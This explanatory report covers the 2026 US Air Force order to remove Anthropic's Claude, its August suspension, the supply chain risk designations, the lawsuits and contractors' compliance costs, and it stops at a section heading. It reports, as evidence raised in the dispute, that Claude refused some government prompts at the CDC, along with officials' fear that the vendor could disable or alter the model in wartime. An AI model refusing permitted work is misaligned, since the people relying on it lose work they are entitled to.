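# How the US Air Force's reversed order to remove Anthropic software affected military AI work

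## Why did the Pentagon ban Anthropic's software?

In July 2026 the US Air Force told its contractors to remove all products of the American AI company Anthropic by September 1. About a month later it told them to "stand by", which meant they did not have to remove anything for the time being. The New York Times reported both notices in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. The Air Force was applying a wider policy of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Since February the department had been ending the use of Anthropic's products in its own systems and in contractors' work for it. The ban arose from a disagreement in contract negotiations over who decides what the military may do with a commercial AI model.

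### The contract and its limits

Anthropic's main product is Claude, a family of general-purpose AI models that answer questions, write code and, when connected to other software, can carry out tasks with little supervision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed, is the fullest public account of how Claude reached the military. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The department's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to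 $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work.

By early 2026, the military depended heavily on Claude. Until shortly before the ban, no other AI system could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

Claude's users must accept a usage policy that lists prohibited uses. The Defense Department's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling, found that the policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic could not directly see how the department used the model or enforce the terms by technical means.

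The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit appeals ruling in a second lawsuit, instead stressed that Anthropic also trains restrictions into the model itself, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Government lawyers in the California case repeatedly cited Claude's refusal of some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem, so the episode is weak evidence about the military version.

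### "All lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department-wide AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Under such a clause, only the law limits how the military uses a model. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put this clause in every contract for AI services.

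Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions, keeping only the old prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials told the New York Times that the company had started with 25 pages of restrictions, which the military thought ridiculous, and that it took several contentious months to get down to those two.

Anthropic's chief executive defended them on different grounds. On weapons, Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's models are too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons and would put both soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. He had offered to work with the department on research to improve the models' reliability, but it had not accepted.

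Amodei wanted the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans ruled out even where it is legal, because he thought the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless alone, but a powerful model could combine them into a full picture of each person's life, across the whole population.

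At a Pentagon meeting with Amodei in February, Hegseth replied by comparing Anthropic to the arms maker Raytheon. He said Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses the missiles it builds, and that such decisions belong to government officials, not corporate executives. Emil Michael, the department's undersecretary for research and engineering, told CBS News that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing" (*Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

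Officials also said the protections Anthropic wanted were redundant, because mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and the department's own policies restricted fully autonomous weapons. Michael offered to acknowledge those laws and policies in writing. Anthropic refused, saying the accompanying legal language would let the military set the safeguards aside whenever it liked.

Even if neither side wanted these uses, they could still disagree, because a promise to obey the law did not cover Amodei's cases. Buying data about Americans is lawful now, whether or not one calls it surveillance, and a department can rewrite its own weapons policy. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested at the time that the quarrel might be about what each side meant by "autonomous" and "surveillance". The Raytheon comparison makes a fair point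 about who commands in war, but it does not settle the matter. A missile maker may also tell its customer what its product cannot reliably do, which was the substance of Amodei's objection on weapons.

The department also worried about what would happen if a borderline case came up during an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. He also said that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit majority took this second incident seriously because it left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Judge Lin gave it little weight because Michael had identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use in question, and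 Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company did not object to it.

### The announcements of February 27

At the meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other Claude as essential to it. He publicly refused the demand on February 26.

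At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department that had already built it into their work. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of seeking a veto over military operations.

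The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic also drew objections from outside the company that week. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* that Sam Altman, who heads its rival OpenAI, questioned the Pentagon's threats and suggested that most of the field shared Anthropic's red lines. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, wrote on February 26, the day before the two posts, that Anthropic's restrictions were reasonable and that language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings". Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems.

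### The formal designation

Published accounts date the formal designation to March 3, 4 or 5, depending on whether they use the date it was signed, delivered or announced. Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk on March 2, and Hegseth made the written determination on March 3. Anthropic received his letter on March 4, the date Liang (2026) gives in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*. The Pentagon made the designation public on March 5, when a senior official confirmed it to reporters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

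There were two designations, each under a different statute. Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that it did not receive the determination under the second statute until March 19.

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems. It lets the government exclude the supplier from the relevant contracts and subcontracts without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. The statute that Hegseth cited in his letter, 10 U.S.C. 3252, applies to the Defense Department's most sensitive information systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons and command of forces. It defines the risk as the chance that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, dates from 2018 and covers agencies across the government. Its definition refers to "any person", which fits an American company more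 easily. Under both, the secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Michael's memo argued that Anthropic met this standard. He wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it. A deployed model does not change on its own, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Judge Lin noted that the government did not rebut this evidence and had since backed away from the claim of backdoor access. The government's remaining argument was that a supplier that disputes how the military uses its product might tamper with a future version. That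 concern is plausible, but it would apply to many software vendors who fall out with a customer.

Using this power against an American company was unusual because Congress had intended it for other targets. Congress passed the older law after lawmakers became concerned in 2010 that a globalized technology industry exposed military networks to attack, and the department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements. The closest precedent Reuters cited, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, was the removal of the Chinese company Huawei from the Pentagon's supply chains. Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that a group of former officials, including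 former CIA director Michael Hayden, told Congress that using the label against Anthropic was "a profound departure from its intended purpose".

On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin read this as a sign that the government did not truly fear sabotage and was punishing the company for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit majority saw an ordinary breakdown in negotiations over contract terms, in a passage Eugene Volokh excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The judges observed that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused a clause the department considered essential.

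### What contractors could still do

Hegseth's post of February 27 went much further than the designation that followed. He wrote that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forced a company like Microsoft, which sells to the Pentagon and also offers Claude to its other customers, to give up one business or the other. Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that he had no legal authority for such a rule and that a designation could cover only the use of Claude on Defense Department contracts.

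According to Amodei (2026) in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, the March 4 letter confirmed this. It applied only to the use of Claude as "a direct part" of contracts with the department, and left contractors free to use the model for everything else. Microsoft's lawyers reached the same view, and the company kept Claude available to customers other than the department. In the California case, the government eventually conceded that Hegseth's wider ban had no basis in statute.

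Justice Department lawyers described an even narrower rule in court, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They said the designation under the older statute would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general license, to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could still forbid this, but only by a separate instruction.

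The position of contractors in March 2026 was less clear than the lawyers made it sound. Lockheed Martin immediately said it would follow the president's and the department's direction and look to other suppliers of language models. Hegseth did not withdraw his post. In a March 5 memo, the department's chief information officer set the internal deadline for removal and told officials to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with defense companies.

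## What did the Air Force order in July, and what did it change in August?

The July order began as an instruction from Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer. In the four months between her first memo and the Air Force's message to contractors, a federal judge blocked one of the two designations behind the Pentagon ban, and Davies restarted the deadline.

### Two memos from the Pentagon

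Davies addressed her first memo to the department's senior leaders. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates it March 6 and reports that the leaders received it the following Monday, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates it March 5. Davies wrote that Anthropic's AI "presents an unacceptable supply chain risk" and gave commanders 180 days to remove it from all the department's systems and networks, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. She also told them to take Anthropic's products off the lists and marketplaces through which the department buys technology.

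Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on work for the department. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and she would consider one only for a mission-critical activity that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. The office requesting the exemption had to send her a plan for managing the risk.

Because Davies wrote to commanders and agency heads, contractors depended on their customers to tell them what the memo required. Some companies passed the news on to their suppliers. In April, General Atomics told suppliers in its *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026) to review the memo and their orders from the company, and warned that it might ask them to confirm compliance. The notice repeated the phrase "unacceptable supply chain risk" from Davies's March text.

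Davies issued a second memo on April 2. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), which is based on copies of the memos, found that the March and April texts were almost identical. But the April memo moved the start of the 180 days to April 2 and omitted the statement that Anthropic was "an unacceptable supply chain risk."

Breaking Defense gave no reason for the deletion, but the timing of a court order may explain it. On March 26 Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked the designation under the older statute while the case continued. She delayed its effect for seven days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), so it took effect on April 2, the date on Davies's second memo. Her order also gave the government until April 6 to report what it had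 done to comply (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

In that report, the government told Judge Lin that the Defense Department had sent a memorandum to its senior leadership on April 2 and would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers", as summarized in MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026). That memorandum may well have been Davies's second memo, though no published account confirms this.

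*Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* (Mayrell, 2026) summarized the rest of the report, in which the government said it had rescinded its earlier guidance against Anthropic, restored access to the company's products and directed contractors to reinstate its services. That is hard to reconcile with a memo from the same week ordering everyone to remove those products within 180 days. Most likely, the department stopped enforcing the blocked designation but kept its plan to leave Anthropic, now as an ordinary change of supplier. Judge Lin's order allowed this because it did not require the department to use Anthropic's products or stop it from lawfully moving to other providers. If so, Davies cut the one phrase that repeated the blocked finding and left the rest of her instruction in place.

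The new memo also moved the deadline, which had already moved once.

| Instruction | Time allowed | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | six months | August 27 |
| Davies's first memo, March 6 | 180 days | September 2 |
| Davies's second memo, April 2 | 180 days | September 29 |
| AFRL's memo, July 9 | fixed date | September 1 |

The official website where contractors report their compliance confirms the September 29 date. If the first memo dates from March 5, as the court says, its 180 days would have run out on September 1, the date the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) later chose. This appears to be a coincidence, because AFRL cited September 29 when it explained its choice.

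### The July order

The Air Force issued its own order on May 21, seven weeks after the second memo. The order was less than a page long and referred to "the recent directive from the DoW CIO", meaning Davies. AFRL, which funds and manages Air Force research, wrote to its contractors on July 9, another seven weeks later. Breaking Defense found no stated reason for the Air Force's delay, but inferred from the dates that each level of the hierarchy had needed time to draft its own plan.

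In a memo, AFRL formally notified contractors of the department-wide requirement to remove "all products and services provided by Anthropic". Contractors had to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report it through an online form by August 1, and finish removing the products by September 1. The requirement also covered Anthropic's subsidiaries and affiliates. As Breaking Defense describes it, the memo was broader than Davies's March instruction, which covered only contractors' work for the department.

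AFRL gave two reasons for setting its deadline four weeks before the department's. It wanted "administrative processing time" so that it would not miss September 29, and it wanted to be able to make any contract changes the removal required. Davies had allowed 180 days, but 98 had passed when AFRL sent its memo and AFRL kept 28 in reserve, which left the contractors 54. They had only 23 days for the inventory. Some had more warning, since AFRL told those who had already answered an earlier notification that they could disregard this one.

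The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, described the July order differently. It reported that many of the country's biggest military contractors, including Lockheed Martin, received a letter from the Air Force in mid-July. The Air Force gave them until September 1 to remove Anthropic's products from all the software they use for weapons and control systems, and warned that failure to comply would put all their business with the Pentagon at risk.

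Breaking Defense and the Times may have described the same document. The deadlines match, and a memo dated July 9 could have reached companies in the middle of the month. But Breaking Defense attributed its memo to AFRL and mentioned no threat to a contractor's other business, while the Times named no office within the Air Force and described a narrower set of software. Neither outlet referred to the other's document.

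Several versions were also probably in circulation. The law firm Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a note to clients dated July 15, warned that even offices within the same agency were sending contractors materially different requests, with varying deadlines and wording. Some offices wanted only a statement of whether the company currently used Anthropic's products, while others wanted a written commitment to remove them by a given date. The AFRL memo and the letter to the big contractors were therefore probably part of the same campaign, though this is unproven. The term "July order" covers both, since both required removal by September 1.

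The injunction did not stop any of this, because the second designation, under the 2018 statute, was still in force. According to Mayer Brown, this was the designation agencies were telling contractors to follow.

### The August notice

In an August notice, the Air Force told the same contractors to "stand by". The Times, which saw a copy, reported that contractors were not required "at this time" to remove from their inventory Anthropic's products and services "that interface with the Department of the Air Force systems and networks". The Air Force also warned that the guidance could change again depending on the outcome of the litigation.

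No published account gives the notice's exact date or the office that sent it. The Times placed it within a month of the mid-July letter, so it probably went out by the middle of August. The reference to the whole Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, suggests that it came from above AFRL. It is unknown whether AFRL sent its own contractors the same message.

The quoted sentence lifts only the duty to remove the software. It does not withdraw the request for an inventory, which had been due on August 1, or encourage contractors to start using Claude in new places, and it sets no new deadline. Companies knew they did not have to start removing the software yet, but they could not tell how long that would last.

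The phrase about products that "interface with" Air Force systems is harder to interpret. It clearly covers a contractor's program that runs on Claude and exchanges data with an Air Force network. It may not cover an engineer who uses Claude on a company computer to write code that the company later delivers to the Air Force, because no Anthropic product then connects to an Air Force system. It would be odd for the Air Force to allow the first use but ban the second, since the connected product poses the more direct security risk. Contractors could reasonably infer that they might keep both, but the published wording leaves this unclear.

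The notice also applied only to the Air Force. A company that worked for the Army or Navy as well, or supplied a larger contractor that had its own certification form, still had to answer their requests.

### What the Air Force reversed

Asked about the apparent reversal, a Pentagon official told the Times that the new Air Force guidance was temporary and that the mandate to remove Anthropic software across the Defense Department was absolute. Both statements could be true for a few weeks. Under Davies's March memo, only she could grant exemptions, and she changed little in the April version. No published account mentions an exemption for Air Force contractors. Without one, the Air Force could still suspend its own September 1 deadline, which fell four weeks before the department's, so a contractor that waited through early September would not yet have missed Davies's deadline. The Air Force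 guidance would conflict with the department's mandate on September 29 unless the Air Force withdrew the notice, Davies granted an exemption or a court intervened first.

The Air Force therefore reversed its instruction to contractors, though "suspended" would be more exact, given the phrase "at this time" and the warning that came with it.

The notice did not reverse the Pentagon's policy of ending its use of Anthropic's products. At a hearing in late July, a Justice Department lawyer told Judge Lin that the Pentagon was still winding down that use and would finish by September 30 (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). On September 3, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). By September 11, the Pentagon was preparing to move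 all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Why the instruction changed

The quoted parts of the notice and the Pentagon official's reply to the Times don't explain why the Air Force changed its instruction. The only clue in the notice is the warning about litigation.

The court cases are still the most plausible cause. Both were awaiting a decision by mid-August. Judge Lin had opened the late-July hearing in one by saying that the government's evidence had, if anything, got worse since the injunction, and the D.C. Circuit had heard argument in the other. When Breaking Defense reported the AFRL memo, it pointed out that a government defeat could force agencies and contractors to undo much of the removal.

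The Air Force might also have had to pay for the work, which would have cost more than waiting a few weeks for the judges. Mayer Brown was advising contractors to record the extra labor and delay, because these could support an "equitable adjustment", a change to a contract's price or schedule that compensates a company for work the government adds.

Neither court ruling can have prompted the notice, since both came later. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it on September 25. The Air Force may have acted in anticipation of a ruling, but this is an inference, because the warning that a court may change the guidance does not establish that the litigation led to it.

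Another possibility is that the Air Force learned from the inventories that the job was bigger than it had expected. The timing fits, since contractors' reports were due about two weeks before the notice probably went out. But no one has published what the companies reported, so the idea can't be tested.

The Times offered a broader explanation, treating the back-and-forth as a sign of Hegseth's difficulty in punishing a company deeply embedded in the defense industry without weakening the military. It also discussed the National Security Agency's continued use of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to look for software flaws. This describes the department's general predicament well, but it is weak evidence about the August notice. The NSA had its own permission to use Mythos on an "experimental" basis, and nothing published connects that permission to the software in Air Force contractors' inventories.

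## What did the two notices mean for contractors in practice?

The July order required contractors to inventory Anthropic's products and remove them. The August notice postponed only the removal work they had not yet done.

The work of removing Claude depended on how a company used it. Canceling a few chatbot subscriptions could take an afternoon, but a company that had built its own products on Claude, or bought software built on it, might need months. Most of the detailed evidence about this work dates from the spring and concerns the Pentagon ban as a whole, but the technical problems were the same in July.

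### Finding Claude

A contractor would begin with the uses it paid for itself, including subscriptions to Claude and in-house programs that send requests to it through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. Even this list can be hard to draw up. The National Law Review's *The Government’s Attempted Anthropic Ban* (2026), a guide for contractors published on August 3, between the two notices, pointed out that departments within a company often adopt AI tools independently. One team may use Claude to write software while another uses it to draft proposals or analyze data, with no central record.

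Indirect use is harder to find. Many software products and cloud platforms run on Claude or offer it as one of several models, and their customers may not know. Breaking Defense raised this problem with the July order, noting that software companies subcontract to and partner with one another so much that a user may not be able to tell which applications rely on Anthropic. The contractor has to ask each supplier whether its product uses Claude and, if so, whether the customer can switch Claude off or choose another model. Smaller companies often have an outside firm run their computer systems, and they have to ask that firm the same questions.

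Some uses of Claude leave no trace in the finished product. In April, TechNet and three other technology trade associations described several of these uses in a D.C. Circuit brief supporting Anthropic, *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Their members used Claude to test products for security flaws, check them against the security certifications the government requires, and write code at every level of their software. Once that code is in a product, a contractor often can't tell which lines came from Claude and can't cleanly remove them.

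It is unclear whether a contractor had to report such code. AFRL's memo covered "products and services provided by Anthropic", and a line of code that an engineer accepted from Claude a year earlier is arguably neither. But the contract clause under the 2018 statute, the one still in force in July, covers anything a contractor uses to perform the contract. TechNet took this to mean that a company had to ask, "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?" On that reading, an engineer would have to stop writing code with Claude for an Air Force project. Requiring the company to rewrite its old Claude-written code too would make little sense, since nobody could check whether the company had found all of it.

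For the last part of the inventory, Mayer Brown advised contractors to separate uses of Anthropic software that directly support a defense contract from those in general business systems and those that serve only commercial customers. The contract clauses mainly concern the direct uses. Taken literally, AFRL's broader memo required companies to search well beyond those.

### Questioning subcontractors and filing the report

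A prime contractor, which deals with the government directly, also had to find out what its subcontractors used. Mayer Brown saw primes sending them long questionnaires in July. The primes asked whether the subcontractor or its own suppliers used Claude, whether anything the subcontractor delivered depended on Claude, and how quickly it could remove Claude. Some even asked about plans to adopt Anthropic's products.

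Some prime contractors wrote their own certification forms, which gave subcontractors two options. A subcontractor could certify that a comprehensive audit of its systems and suppliers had found no Anthropic products, or it could disclose that it used them and attach a plan to remove them by a fixed date. A company that supplied several prime contractors might receive several different forms in the same week. One form was so badly worded that a company could arguably have chosen either option.

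Signing was risky because many questionnaires cited the federal law on false statements, which makes it a crime to knowingly give the government false information. An honest mistake after a real search is not a knowing falsehood, but a small company that certified a "comprehensive audit" when it had only emailed its staff would struggle to defend that statement if Claude later turned up in its software. Mayer Brown advised companies to state which contracts and systems they had checked and to certify only what they had verified.

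Contractors filed their reports through AFRL's online form, but some reports could be due before the August 1 deadline. Contracts that contain the clause under the 2018 statute generally require a company to report a covered use within three business days of finding it. A company that found Claude in its work for such a contract on Tuesday, July 14 would have had to report it by Friday, July 17. Other contractors received requests even though their contracts did not contain the clause.

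### Replacing the model

If a product lets users choose among models, replacing Claude can mean changing a setting. It takes much longer if a company has built its own software around Claude. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), a law firm's bulletin updated on March 27, warned that contractors would have to rework their internal tools, data pipelines and prompts for another model. A prompt that works well with one model may give worse answers with another, so the company also has to test the reworked software before relying on it.

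Reported times for replacing Claude vary widely. TechNet told the court that some of its members would need at least six months of development and model training to reach the same level of security, and that many had found no workable substitute for some of the tasks they gave Claude. TechNet and the other associations were arguing for Anthropic and did not name the companies, so their figure probably describes the hard cases. The software company Labrynth had moved its customer products from Claude to Google's Gemini by early April, about five weeks after the ban, according to Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban's fallout* (2026).

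AFRL's timetable suited companies like Labrynth. A contractor that needed six months could not finish in 54 days. To meet the deadline, it would have had to start by the beginning of March. Even the 180 days in Davies's April memo were slightly too short for that contractor.

Removing software in a hurry can also create security problems. McCarter & English's *Don't Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation*, a law firm's note from before the March injunction, told contractors to conduct a formal review before changing systems that hold sensitive government information. It also warned that small companies used AI to write the extensive documentation required for the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification, and that some might not be able to afford certification without it. The firm gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because small companies have few people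 who could write the documents without AI.

If the change affects the price, schedule or technical approach of a project, the contractor has to ask the government to amend the contract. This is slow because the contractor may have to propose a solution and wait for the contracting officer to agree before changing the product.

### A hypothetical contractor

This example is hypothetical, and all its amounts are invented. A company with 30 employees does research for AFRL and also has commercial customers. Its engineers use a Claude-based coding assistant on all their projects. For one AFRL contract, the company also built a tool that searches technical documents and uses Claude to summarize what it finds. An hour of staff time costs the company $120.

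The company receives AFRL's memo on July 9. It spends 90 hours looking for Claude and questioning its suppliers. Reviewing its contracts and filing the report takes another 20 hours, plus $5,000 for a lawyer. Because September 1 is so close, the company starts on the replacements before the inventory is complete. It pays $6,000 for a year's license for a different coding assistant and begins testing another model in the search tool. The August notice arrives on August 14, a date also chosen for the example.

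| Work | Spent by August 1 | Spent August 2–14 | Not yet spent on August 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and questions to suppliers | $10,800 | $0 | $0 |
| Contract review, lawyer and report | $7,400 | $0 | $0 |
| New coding assistant | $12,000 | $3,600 | $2,400 |
| New model for the search tool | $4,800 | $8,400 | $15,600 |
| Total | $35,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 |

The company has spent $35,000 by August 1 and $47,000 by the time it hears that it may stop. It can put off the remaining $18,000, a little over a quarter of the total cost. Most of that money would pay for retesting the search tool. The share would be larger for a company with a complicated product, because retesting would make up more of its costs. It would be close to zero for a company that only had to search its systems and cancel some subscriptions.

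A contractor might recover some of its costs through an equitable adjustment, which it can request even if the government never formally amended the contract. The law firm McCarter & English said such a claim requires a written instruction from the contracting officer, costs tied to a particular contract, and records made at the time. The firm noted that after an earlier ban on Chinese telecommunications equipment, most contractors that tried to reconstruct their costs afterward recovered nothing.

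By these standards, the company's best claim is for the $13,200 it has spent on the search tool, which serves a single AFRL contract. Even that claim depends on whether AFRL's memo counts as an instruction from the contracting officer. The other $33,800 is harder to recover because the inventory covered the whole company and the coding assistant also serves commercial customers. The company could claim part of this if its timesheets show which hours went to which contract. Work on the replacements after August 14 would also be harder to charge to the Air Force, because by then the Air Force had told the company that removal was not required.

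A subcontractor would be worse off if its only instruction came from a prime contractor. In an April letter, General Atomics asked its suppliers to take "appropriate measures" but said the letter did not authorize them to depart from the terms of their orders. A supplier that replaced Claude in response would have struggled to argue that General Atomics had ordered the change.

### Complying early or waiting

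If the same company had replaced both tools in March, right after Hegseth's post, it would have paid the full $65,000 and gained nothing from the August notice. It would also have had almost no chance of recovering the money, because it had only a social media post and no instruction from a contracting officer. But it could have worked at its own pace, then reported in July that it no longer used Claude and carried on.

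A company that had done only the inventory and the report before August 14 would have been in the best position that day, having spent $18,200 and kept the other $46,800. But waiting would have been risky. If the Air Force had not changed its instruction, the company would have had 18 days left to do 340 hours of work, and could have lost all its business with the Pentagon if it failed.

Waiting also saved less than it seemed to, because the department's own deadline of September 29 still applied. On August 14, that deadline was 46 days away, which was enough time for the hypothetical company but not for one that needed six months. A company that stopped all work when it read "stand by" would have used up much of its remaining time.

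The better course was to prepare a replacement without switching to it. The National Law Review recommended this in August, telling contractors to find out what alternatives they had and how quickly they could move to them, but not necessarily to give up Claude yet. McCarter & English had similarly warned in the spring that overreacting to a designation that a court then overturned would do as much harm as underreacting to one that survived. The advice changed after the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, when lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that companies consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

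### What companies said and did

Almost all of the companies' public statements concern the February ban and predate the Air Force's message to contractors. In early March, Alexander Harstrick, managing partner of the investment firm J2 Ventures, told CNBC that ten of the firm's companies that worked with the Defense Department had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it (McNamee, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). He said most of them had large defense contracts and so interpreted the requirements very strictly. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported on March 6 that Anthropic was losing big partnerships with defense contractors.

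The J2 companies acted within about a week of Hegseth's post, long before any deadline. Other contractors probably also acted early. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that before the March 26 injunction, defense contractors using Claude in their work had begun to reassess their reliance on it and that many were looking to end it. The finding does not establish how many did so.

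On March 10, Microsoft (2026), which built Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the department, asked the California court to suspend the designation for existing contracts. Microsoft argued that the department had given itself six months to move away from Claude but given contractors no time, so they "must act immediately" to change their products and contracts. It expected costs for re-engineering, replacements and legal work, and warned that the disruption could hamper US forces.

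Davies's first memo, which reached military leaders only the day before Microsoft filed its brief, gave contractors 180 days to comply. That weakens the claim that they had to act at once. But six weeks later TechNet told the D.C. Circuit that the department was pressing the group's members to start within days or weeks, because contracting officers could demand a statement of compliance under each contract. TechNet also said companies had already begun paying for re-engineering and legal advice.

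Labrynth, which makes software for permits and compliance documents, was less disrupted in the spring. It stopped building customer products on Claude because of Trump's order to all federal agencies, not the Pentagon's rules for contractors, but kept using Claude internally for coding and design. Harold Schultz Neto, its head of product and AI, was more worried about losing Claude as a programming tool than about replacing it in the products.

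Axios' *AI policy's new power center* reported that, according to an Anthropic lawyer, at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts. This widely reported number is weak evidence about defense contractors, because the customers ranged from pharmaceutical to financial technology companies and many of them probably had no defense work. Judge Lin's August ruling also describes inquiries rather than cancellations, from more than 100 business customers who expressed fear, confusion and doubt about being associated with Anthropic.

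The only company statement about the July order in the press accounts came from Lockheed Martin. In a New York Times article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, a spokesperson declined to discuss the Air Force's letter directly but said Lockheed expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single language model for any part of its work.

Lockheed's statement is believable because the company had said in March that it would look to other suppliers. It also fits the technical evidence, since software that already works with several models is the easiest to change. But the statement described the expected effect on Lockheed's business as a whole and did not cover its suppliers. A cost that would be minor for Lockheed could be serious for a 30-person subcontractor.

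The Times found other contractors reluctant to discuss the ban and suggested they might be afraid of angering their biggest customer. Washington Technology met the same reluctance in the spring, when several industry sources would speak only anonymously and one said companies were increasingly worried about "contractual retribution".

Neither the Times nor Breaking Defense gave a total cost for the July order or said how many companies it affected. TechNet and Microsoft described types of cost but gave no dollar amounts, and both wrote about the ban months before the Air Force's order. Judge Lin's ruling includes a revenue estimate, but it covers Anthropic's potential losses rather than what contractors paid to replace Claude. Anthropic feared losing 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue if the full restrictions stood.

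## What did the court rulings require of contractors?

None of the four main rulings ordered a contractor to remove Claude. The judges decided whether the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic could stand, and contractors had to work out what that meant for their own contracts. By the end of September, Judge Lin had struck down one designation and the D.C. Circuit had upheld the other. Contractors still could not use Claude in their work for the Defense Department, but they could use it elsewhere.

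### Two statutes and two lawsuits

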